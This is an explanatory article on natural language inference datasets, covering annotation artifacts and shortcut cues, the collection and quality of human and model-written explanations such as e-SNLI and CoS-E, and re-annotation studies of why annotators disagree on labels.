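# Explanations in place of labels in natural language inference and related language tasks

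## What an inference label records and what it leaves out

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers have used the task since the mid-2000s, at first under the name "recognising textual entailment", to test how well software handles the meaning of sentences. For most of that time they scored only the label. Since 2018 some have also asked for reasons, both in NLI and in related tasks such as fact-checking and question answering, and a few recent tasks require only reasons.

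Much of this work rests on one dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They recruited writers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave this example:

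| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people each chose a label, and the pair received a gold label (the label a dataset treats as correct) if at least three of the five labels matched. All five matched for 58% of these pairs.

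Using photo captions solved a problem in earlier datasets. Suppose one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same event, but are neutral if they may describe different ones. Since both captions describe a single photo, a worker could usually assume that they referred to the same scene and the same things in it. An SNLI label therefore records the relation between two sentences under that assumption, but not the reasoning behind the label.

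NLI became a standard test partly because it seemed to draw on every other language skill. To label a pair correctly, a reader may need word meanings, grammar and common knowledge, and Bowman and colleagues argued that entailment and contradiction are central to meaning at every level, from single words to whole texts. Other tasks also reduce to NLI. A summary, for instance, is accurate only if the original text entails it. SNLI's size also helped, because earlier hand-labelled challenge sets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. Its successor MultiNLI, with premises from fiction, letters, conversation and other genres, later became part of GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests.

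### Right labels from wrong reasoning

One SNLI pair has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". All five annotators chose contradiction. A reader reaches that answer by knowing that people do not inspect uniforms in their sleep. But "sleeping" is one of the words most typical of SNLI's contradictions, because it contradicts almost any activity in a caption. A program that had learned only to associate the word with contradiction would give the same answer, and a program that guessed at random would give it one time in three.

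In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of such habits. They trained a simple text classifier, which treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not have been doing inference, but it still got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored between 52% and 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

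The cues came from how people write when they have to invent three sentences and want to finish quickly. To write something certainly true, workers generalised, replacing a dog with an "animal" or a beach with "outdoors". For something possibly true they added a purpose or an adjective, and for something false they used "nobody", "sleeping" or, because so many of the photos showed dogs, "cat". Length was also a cue, because entailed hypotheses were often the premise with words removed, while neutral ones tended to be longer. The example in the instructions may have encouraged these patterns, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about catching a stick.

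Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading NLI models of the time on two sets of items: those the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. The second figure is still far above chance, so the models had learned something beyond the cues, but less than their overall scores suggested. Simply filtering the data would not remove the cues. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word in the other two classes and make it a cue for those.

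A program can also find the right label by a shortcut that uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, gave the example of the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The label is entailment, and a program can get it by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the judge and the actor are swapped in the premise, the check still gives entailment, which is now wrong. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs built from templates. They cover this pattern and two narrower ones, in which the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise or one of its grammatical units. The shortcut gives the right label for half of the pairs. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly perfect on that half but mostly scored under 10% on the other, where guessing would have given 50%.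 The training data did little to prevent this, because MultiNLI contained 2,158 examples that fit the overlap rule and only 261 that broke it.

### Whether the shortcuts persist

Current models do much better than those older ones on ordinary items. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested 13 language models on labelling MultiNLI pairs on which at least 80 of 100 annotators had agreed. Google's Gemma 4 31B got 94.5% right, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models got between 91.7% and 93.1%. Only the smallest models did badly, with one at 59%.

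The cues have not gone away, however. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test items, a change that leaves many of them unanswerable for a human reader, and computed how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

Every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI. The same systems kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues because its writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, which writes out reasoning before it answers, showed almost no gap (43% against 38%), but this result comes from one model on 400 items per task.

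To test whether the models had memorised MultiNLI, which has been online for years, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis assembled 368 new items from text that appeared after 1 September 2026. When nouns were removed from the items, all eight language models kept more of their performance on those in MultiNLI's style than on those free of the known cues, which suggests that they relied on shortcuts rather than memory. The same models scored 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can evidently draw the inference without the cues. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the new items had only one human annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. A model's behaviour on sentences with words removed is also weak evidence of how it handles intact ones.

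Training a model on a dataset can strengthen the dataset's habits in the model. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 92.6% on SNLI but fell from 76.9% to 65.9% on average across harder datasets from elsewhere. Having a language model write the data does not remove the cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI got 72% on SNLI's own items and 88% on items written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had apparently picked up the crowd workers' habits and applied them more consistently.

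Word overlap also still inflates scores, though less for the strongest models. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning with the labels true, false and uncertain, turned out to contain such a cue, because the statement to be judged appears in the paragraph only when the answer is true or false. On the subsets where the cue could not help, GPT-4o's score dropped from 65.6% to between 51% and 55%, and GPT-5.5's from 88.8% to between 83% and 85%.

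The complaint against labels has changed since 2018, when the fear was that models could not do inference at all. Now the problem is that a model that can both do inference and use cues gets the same mark for an item whichever it did. One response is to repair the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways of doing so, collecting new hard items and filtering out those that show shortcuts. These repairs make a score more informative, but only about cues somebody has already thought of. The alternative is to change what the task requires. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, calls three-way labelling a highly simplified way of modelling reasoning, and hopes that requiring an explanation would both constrain how a model decides and give some insight into how it does so. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring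 AI Reasoning*, make the same case for reasoning benchmarks in general. They argue that a final answer gives almost no help in tracing why a model succeeded or failed, so the intermediate steps should themselves be evaluated.

### How far an explanation can replace the label

The mildest change keeps the label and adds an explanation. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) did this for all of SNLI. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction and a worker's explanation reads "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A model trained on such data outputs both a label and an explanation. To see whether explanations are harder than labels to get right without the premise, the paper repeated the hypothesis-only test. On the first 100 test items, a network without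 the premise got 66 labels right. A similar network that wrote explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100, including partial credit for incomplete explanations. Part of the gap reflects how poorly networks wrote in 2018, since even the best explanation writer reached only 64% with both sentences as input. Still, one would expect explanations to be harder, because a word like "sleeping" in the hypothesis can suggest the label without supplying the facts needed to explain it.

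In a stronger design, the model produces the explanation first and derives the label from it. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to generate an explanation from the two sentences and another to predict the label from the explanation alone. Given human explanations, the second network was right 96.83% of the time. Its accuracy must depend partly on how people phrase their reasons for each label, because a correct explanation doesn't always contain all the reasoning needed to determine the label. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

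In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) gives a general form in which a model first produces an explanation z from the input x and then a label y with probability p(y | x, z). Chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, has this form. Because the model still has x when it predicts the label, it can in principle do so without using z. In the two-network version, the label network receives only z, so the probability is p(y | z) and the label can depend on x only through the explanation.

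The most thorough way to replace labels is to give models no label to predict. Chan and colleagues took MultiNLI pairs that most annotators had called contradictions and asked models to write an explanation that would reconcile the two sentences. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" are compatible if Cassie's daily chore is to fetch coffee for her colleagues. An explanation succeeds if it does not contradict the premise and if the two together entail the hypothesis. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding on 62.6% of the pairs. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate of the 13 models at labelling, succeeded on fewer than half. The labelling and reconciliation scores are not strictly comparable, because people agreed on the labelling items but disagreed on the pairs to reconcile. The evaluation also still relies on labels, since Gemma 4 31B judged each explanation by assigning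 ordinary NLI labels.

### The forms an explanation can take

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) surveys 65 datasets of human explanations and finds three main forms, all of which explain why an input has a particular label. In one example, the premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the label is contradiction.

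A highlight marks words of the input as the evidence, here perhaps "track" and "yard". It should be short and also sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone would support the label. Some researchers also require it to be comprehensive, meaning that the unmarked words would not support the label. A free-text explanation uses ordinary sentences and can bring in facts from outside the input, such as "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A structured explanation follows a fixed form, such as a chain of facts or a tree in which "Erin is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are kind" lead to "Erin is kind".

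Abzianidze denies that highlights are explanations, because they pick out words without showing how they are related. Given a premise about drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease and a hypothesis that drugs are used to treat it, a highlight can mark "slow down" and "treated" but can't explain why slowing a disease counts as treating it. Free text can explain this, but the same explanation can be worded in many ways, which makes automatic marking unreliable. This is Abzianidze's main argument for proofs that a program can check.

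### Whose reasoning an explanation shows

When supporters of explanation tasks say that such tasks reveal reasoning, as they often do, they could mean that an explanation shows how a person judged the pair or that it shows how a model computed its answer. These are separate claims, and even the first is uncertain for e-SNLI. The workers who wrote its explanations received each pair with its label, so their explanations justify a given label and may or may not match how they would have chosen one themselves.

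The usual terms for assessing a model's explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Suppose a program labels the pair about the sleeping man a contradiction only because the hypothesis contains "sleeping". A separate text generator, trained on human explanations, then adds that nobody can inspect a uniform while asleep. This explanation is true and convincing, but it is unfaithful because the premise played no part in the decision. "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'" would be a faithful explanation, but it would not convince people that the label was right.

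Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. If a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation for the program's actual grounds may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a neural network will ever be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful one is for a particular model and particular inputs. Chain of thought calls for the same caution. The reasoning appears before the answer, so it looks like the cause, but Sun notes that a coherent trace may still be a rationalisation after the fact.

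## Collecting human explanations: what people write when asked why

Collecting a large set of explanations takes many writers, who are usually paid a small amount per item and so have a reason to write as little as the task allows. Camburu and colleagues collected e-SNLI on Mechanical Turk and built much of their quality control into the form that workers filled in.

### Highlighting, then writing

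Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label, and had to explain why the pair had that label. Workers first highlighted the words that seemed essential. For an entailment pair, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for a contradiction, at least one in each sentence. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, a rule meant to keep them from confusing the two sentences.

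In the second step, the worker wrote an explanation using the highlighted words. The explanation had to include at least half of them with the same spelling, because requiring all of them might have made sentences ungrammatical. It also had to include words the worker had not highlighted, to connect the highlighted ones. The form rejected explanations shorter than three words and copies of the premise or hypothesis.

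The instructions required explanations of entailment to account for every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, whereas a single reason was enough for a neutral or contradictory pair. Explanations also had to make sense on their own, so Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

In total, 6,325 workers took part. They wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets, which researchers hold back for tuning and scoring models.

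The published dataset also includes the highlights, but those for neutral pairs are of little use by themselves. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk". The highlight covers the man and the running. The label is neutral because the premise does not mention running, and annotators cannot highlight missing information. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise against judging a model's highlights by human highlights of this kind.

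### Good and empty explanations

In one neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis calls them a mother and daughter. The worker's explanation, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother," identifies both assumptions that the premise leaves open.

Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, quotes a much worse explanation. The premise is "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival", the hypothesis is "Men are attending a festival", and the explanation is "The men are attending the festival." The explanation only changes the hypothesis's articles, so a check for exact copies would miss it.

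To measure how common such failures were, Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand. An explanation that gave two of three required reasons scored two thirds, and one that only fitted the two sentences into a stock phrase, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", scored zero. They then listed 56 of these templates, searched the whole dataset for explanations within ten edits of a template, and collected replacements for the 11% that matched.

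The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. The three label rates average about 12%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure unless the sample contained unusually few entailment pairs.

Camburu and colleagues give two reasons why entailment was the hardest label to explain. Workers wanted to be brief and often mentioned only one of several required points. Also, in many entailment pairs the hypothesis is little more than the premise with words removed, so workers had almost nothing to explain and restated it. The stricter instructions for entailment must also have contributed, since an incomplete explanation lost marks only for that label.

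Even after the replacements, the explanations remained formulaic. In later work, Camburu and colleagues found that they largely followed 28 patterns, each tied to one label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Wiegreffe and Marasović do not consider this a defect in itself, because a pattern like "X is another form of Y" can supply the fact needed for the inference. A stock phrase with whole sentences copied into it adds no information. They recommend a pilot study before any large collection to see how people naturally explain the task. If the explanations have a regular structure, the collection form should be designed around it.

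### Copied explanations in CoS-E

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) used a similar two-step form to collect explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Their dataset is called Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E). One question is about why people couldn't understand a man who had got drunk. The correct choice is "slurred speech", and the worker's explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

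Workers again knew the correct answer. They had to highlight at least one word of the question and write at least four words not simply copied from the question or the choices. Only one person explained each question, so nobody could compare explanations of the same question. Version 1.0 has 8,560 questions with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 10,962 with five.

Version 1.11 contains explanations reused across many questions, which such checks cannot detect. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] is the explanation for 529 different questions, probably all from one worker. "Health complications" appears 134 times, once as the reason for filling a printer with ink. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the dataset. "Health complications" is also shorter than the required four words, which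 suggests that the checks did not always work.

Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations in CoS-E were noisy, but found them good enough to train a model that writes explanations. They are a poor standard for grading such a model, because a sensible explanation would lose marks for not resembling a noisy one. According to *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023), a later dataset, ECQA, covers the same questions with explanations that address every answer choice, and people prefer these to the ones in CoS-E.

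Supervising workers more closely also helps. For VCR, a dataset of questions about images, workers had to pass an exam that included a written explanation, and the lead researcher reviewed their work every 48 hours. Almost every explanation in VCR is unique. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest a cheaper method, having a second group of workers edit what the first group wrote. When other researchers had workers edit NLI hypotheses instead of inventing them, the hypotheses contained fewer cues that give away the label.

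### Three things called an explanation

Better supervision does not settle what workers should be writing. Tan argues that researchers use the word "explanation" for three different things.

The first is a proximal mechanism, which shows how the label follows from the text. Suppose a fact-checker must decide whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, given a sentence that introduces the album and another that reads "It was released on July 1, 1997". A proximal mechanism is that "it" refers to the album and the date is its release date. This is "proximal" because it leaves out more basic steps, such as 1997 being a year.

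Tan uses "evidence" to mean highlighted parts of a text, in this case the two sentences. Like Abzianidze, Tan denies that these highlights explain anything, though they may still help train models.

A procedure is a rule that someone can follow. For example, to decide whether a text describes two people as married, one can check whether "and his wife" appears between their names. Psychologists usually distinguish procedures from explanations, because a person can use a cash machine without understanding how it works.

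What people write also depends on the question they are asked. "Why does this input have this label?" is too open to produce useful answers, so researchers ask narrower questions. For film reviews, one team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and another asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. People following these two instructions highlight different words in the same review. Neither instruction covers the words that support the opposite label, although a mixed review is positive only because its praise outweighs its complaints.

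CoS-E may show the same effect. Its form asked why an answer was "the most appropriate", and some workers answered by ruling out the other choices. Rajani and colleagues took this as a sign that the questions were hard, but "most appropriate" also implies a comparison with the other choices. These effects are hard to study because researchers often do not publish the wording of their questions. Tan could not determine the exact question in 8 of 18 papers that collected free-text explanations.

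### Whether people can give their reasons

Tan's more basic doubt is whether people who know the right label can explain it at all. The philosopher Robert Wilson and the psychologist Frank Keil argued in 1998 that explaining requires a deeper understanding than predicting. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. The same may be true of common sense. Everyone knows not to slap a stranger, but explaining why in terms of a moral theory is much harder.

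People also misreport their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's accounts of their mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Tan gives the example of university admissions, where people can cite legitimate information about a candidate to justify a preference based on race. If they are unaware of the bias, even an honest explanation will omit it.

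Everyday explanations are always incomplete, because nobody starts from axioms and writes down every step. Tan concludes that researchers should not assume human explanations are valid, and notes that people readily explain even incorrect labels.

Some of these objections apply to e-SNLI more than others. Misreporting matters less because the workers were justifying a given label, and a reader can judge that justification without knowing what the worker was thinking. The car example is also less relevant, since the label for many pairs depends on a simple fact that most people can state. Incompleteness is a more serious problem, because a model trained on the explanations learns only from the steps that people wrote down. Tan concedes that incomplete explanations can still be very useful if researchers study what people leave out and which parts of the reasoning they find worth mentioning.

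### Whether the explanations are valid arguments

Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, measured how much people leave out of explanations in e-SNLI and two sets of school science questions, WorldTree and QASC. Researchers wrote the WorldTree explanations, which average six sentences, while crowd workers made the QASC explanations by choosing two facts from a fixed collection.

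The method has three steps. The annotator first turns each item into an argument. For an e-SNLI entailment pair, the premise and the explanation together become the argument's premises, and the hypothesis becomes its conclusion. Neutral and contradictory pairs were not part of the study. Next, the annotator translates every sentence into first-order logic, so that "A bean plant is a kind of plant" becomes:

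∀x (beanPlant(x) → plant(x))

In the last step, the annotator asks whether the translated premises Φ entail the translated conclusion ψ, written Φ ⊨ ψ. The entailment holds if ψ is true in every possible situation in which every premise in Φ is true.

A WorldTree question shows how demanding this test is. It asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation says that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Most readers would accept this. Logically, however, it does not rule out that the environment affects inherited characteristics too. Valentino and colleagues were charitable and read the last statement as "affects only". The argument still failed, because it also needs the premise that whatever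 a change in the environment affects, the environment affects. They classed it as missing a plausible premise, one of five possible verdicts:

| Verdict (% of explanations) | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise is needed | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.4 |
| Valid, but some premises are redundant | 26.5 | 7.8 | 31.4 |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would repair it | 38.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
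| Invalid because of a logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" | 6.1 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| No discernible argument | 16.3 | 35.3 | 9.8 |

The paper concludes that most human explanations are not valid arguments, based on an average of 57.7% invalid explanations across the three datasets. This conclusion does not hold for e-SNLI alone, where 62.7% were valid. The numbers are also rough, partly because two annotators who judged the same items agreed on 70% to 75% of them. The paper reports samples of 100 explanations per dataset, but the percentages fit samples of about 50, which would give e-SNLI's 37.3% invalid rate a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

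The results depend on whether a missing premise counts as a fault. If we assume readers will supply it, as they do in ordinary conversation, about 80% of e-SNLI explanations and 78% of WorldTree explanations are acceptable. Even then, only 47% of QASC explanations are acceptable, probably in part because two ready-made facts are often too few to connect a question to its answer.

Validity is also a poor measure of whether an explanation is informative. The explanation that the men are attending the festival makes a valid argument only because it repeats the hypothesis, and a conclusion follows from any premises that include it. Valentino and colleagues class such repetitions as redundant. But their top class would include the stock phrase "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", which Camburu and colleagues discarded as uninformative. Together with the premise, the phrase entails the hypothesis,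 and neither part is redundant. Checking validity can reveal a gap in an explanation, but a person still has to judge whether the explanation is informative.

The translation into logic is slow and requires trained specialists. *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations* (Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes later work that does this kind of verification by combining language models with theorem provers, which are programs that check proofs automatically.

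### Explanations written by language models

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) still describes collecting good human explanations as slow, costly and impossible to automate. Many researchers now have language models write explanations instead.

One danger is that a model will justify almost any label. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four models to explain each label for 500 NLI pairs, but let them decline when a label made no sense. Three of the models explained all three labels for every pair, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87 labels per pair. Four human experts had together explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair on the same set.

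Zuo and colleagues then had the models score their own explanations from 0 to 1. When a model saw one explanation at a time, its average score was between 0.71 and 0.85. When it saw all its explanations for a pair together, the average fell to between 0.50 and 0.73. Discarding low-scoring explanations generally brought the remaining labels closer to those people choose. All four models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining.

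If people choose the labels, model-written explanations can replace human ones for some purposes. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) had models estimate how 100 people's labels for a pair were distributed. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the estimate matches exactly. GPT-4o's error was 0.265 without explanations. It fell to 0.187 with four human labels and the explanations people wrote for them, and to 0.192 with the same labels and explanations by GPT-4o. With one explanation for each possible label and no human labels, it was 0.252. In a test with Llama 3, explanations taken from unrelated pairs made the estimates clearly worse, so the content of the explanations also mattered.

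The evidence is mixed on whether human or model-written explanations are better for training and testing classifiers. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, added explanations to the input of four small classifiers. On 840 e-SNLI pairs, human explanations raised accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, and the best model-written ones by 19. On a set of health claims, the model-written explanations helped more than the human ones. The e-SNLI comparison is uneven because Dhaini and colleagues told the models not to hint at the label, whereas e-SNLI's workers had no such instruction and often gave it away in their wording.

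Models can also help people write explanations. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), a dataset about unusual situations in images, used GPT-4o to make human explanations clearer and more specific. On a five-point scale of specificity, the original human explanations averaged 2.29, GPT-4o's own averaged 3.46, and the edited human ones averaged 3.63. These scores do not measure whether the editing made the explanations more accurate.

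Workers for e-SNLI highlighted words before writing their explanations. This step was meant to help them, but it seems to help models less. In *LiTEx* (2025), giving models highlights did not make their explanations more like human ones, and sometimes made them slightly less so. Giving the models a list of the kinds of reasons people use worked better.

Model-written explanations are also less varied. Chen and colleagues measured how similar explanations of the same pair were in words, grammar and meaning, and found that sets written entirely by people varied more than sets in which some explanations had been replaced with model-written ones.

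## Re-annotation studies: why people disagree about a label

Explanations of a given label, like those in e-SNLI, cannot show why another reader might have chosen a different one. In re-annotation studies, new people label existing NLI pairs, and in the later studies they also give their reasons. Much of this work uses Barbara Plank's term "human label variation" (2022) for cases where people have valid reasons to label the same item differently.

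### Disagreement that more votes do not settle

In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 crowd workers re-label nearly 500 pairs. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) recount in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* that neither adding annotators nor adding context resolved the disagreements. If people had disagreed only because some were careless, the larger vote would have brought out the right label.

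In 2020 Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal published ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items. They drew on SNLI, MultiNLI and a third dataset, choosing items on which the original annotators had low agreement. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that people still disagreed on most of these items. Nighojkar and colleagues report that models did little better than chance on the items with the least agreement. Neutral was the most common majority label among items with less than 80% agreement, and the least common among items on which everyone agreed.

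With 100 labels for an item, researchers can replace the gold label with a distribution, such as 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction. This preserves the minority's choices but not their reasons. Some may have taken a word in a different sense and others may have misread the sentence, but the percentages would be the same either way. People who chose the same label may also have had different reasons for it.

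Label distributions also depend on who does the labelling. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels that four separate groups gave to the same 15 pairs. Only 2.2% of the comparisons between groups gave identical percentages, but groups of four or five people can rarely match the percentages of a group of 100 exactly. The order of the three labels is more informative. It matched in 43.3% of the comparisons, which suggests that even the order often changes with the group.

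### Two questions in one hypothesis

To find out why people disagree, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to explain their own labels in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*. An explanation is ecologically valid in this sense if the annotator wrote it while choosing the label. Their dataset, LiveNLI, covers 122 MultiNLI pairs. At most two of the five original annotators had agreed on 60 of the pairs, three on 50, and all five on 12.

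The 48 new annotators, all native English speakers, judged whether each hypothesis was most likely to be true, false or possibly either, and could choose more than one answer. They then highlighted the relevant words and explained every label they had chosen. Each pair received at least 10 explanations, for a total of 1,415. Even the 12 pairs whose five original labels had all matched drew different labels. The annotators who departed from the original label gave legitimate reasons, so a pair can have more than one defensible answer even when five labels agree.

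One premise reports that most pundits side with the television commentator George Stephanopoulos, arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable. According to the hypothesis, he has "a very large pundit following" because of this stance. The annotators' labels averaged 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction. Four of their explanations show what lay behind these figures:

| Question the annotator addressed | Label | Reason |
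|---|---|---|
| Does he have a very large following? | entailment | "Most pundits" could mean a very large following. |
| Does he have a very large following? | neutral | "Most" might be only two pundits out of three. |
| Do they follow him because of his stance? | neutral | They might follow him for some other reason. |
| Do they follow him because of his stance? | contradiction | One event does not create a large following overnight, so he must have had it already. |

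The first two annotators disagreed about whether "most" implies "very large". The last two accepted that he had a large following and disagreed about its cause, which the second annotator had mentioned only as a further doubt. Linguists call the question that a statement addresses its "question under discussion". Jiang and colleagues found that annotators had addressed different questions in 28 of the 122 pairs, the third most common source of disagreement. They also asked GPT-3 to explain this pair, and its output addressed only whether "most" implies "large".

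Experts had not fully anticipated why the annotators disagreed. Jiang and de Marneffe had earlier classified 110 of these pairs by the linguistic features they thought caused the disagreement. When a member of the LiveNLI team reclassified the pairs using the annotators' own explanations, the two classifications matched poorly, with an agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the mismatch may come from changes to the categories, such as the addition of "question under discussion".

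LiveNLI also contains within-label variation, where people give the same label for different reasons. In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker had named winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Only the first annotator needed to assume that both sentences were about the same season. Jiang and colleagues counted 16 such cases, in about 13% of the pairs. They treated two explanations as different if the explanations focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

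The explanations also revealed some mistakes. Across three pairs, six responses came from people who had misread the sentences, and all six labels differed from everyone else's. Without the explanations, these labels would have looked like genuine variation.

### Separating errors from variation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed their dataset, VariErr, to make this separation systematically. They took 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and used four annotators: three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author.

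In the first round, each of the four annotators gave every item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each, or answered "I don't know". This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, without the annotators' names. Each of the four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments in total.

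A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it approves their own explanation for it in the second round.

Some errors under this rule are obvious slips. In one pair, the premise is that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis is that they helped to convert them. An annotator had labelled the pair as entailment because both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has such a speaker, so the explanation may have been meant for another pair. All four annotators, including the one who wrote the explanation, rejected it.

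In a less clear case, the premise is that newspaper preprints can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. A third chose contradiction because the text mentions cents and not $5. This annotator later no longer accepted that explanation, although two of the other three annotators did, so contradiction counts as an error. Because the rule detects changes of mind, it will never identify an error by an annotator who never reconsiders.

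Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement before and after removing rejected explanations. Their measure gives partial credit when two people's sets of labels overlap.

| Explanations included | Number | Different labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their own author approved | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three annotators approved | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

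The method itself produces some of this rise, especially in the last row, because removing whatever most colleagues reject necessarily increases agreement. The second row is better evidence that errors had inflated the disagreement, because the people who wrote those explanations withdrew them. The items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so errors account for only part of the variation.

The paper also reports that annotators identified their own errors in 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). This figure must include every item in which someone rejected at least one of their own explanations, because the stricter rule gives only 129 label errors, which could affect at most 129 items (about 26%).

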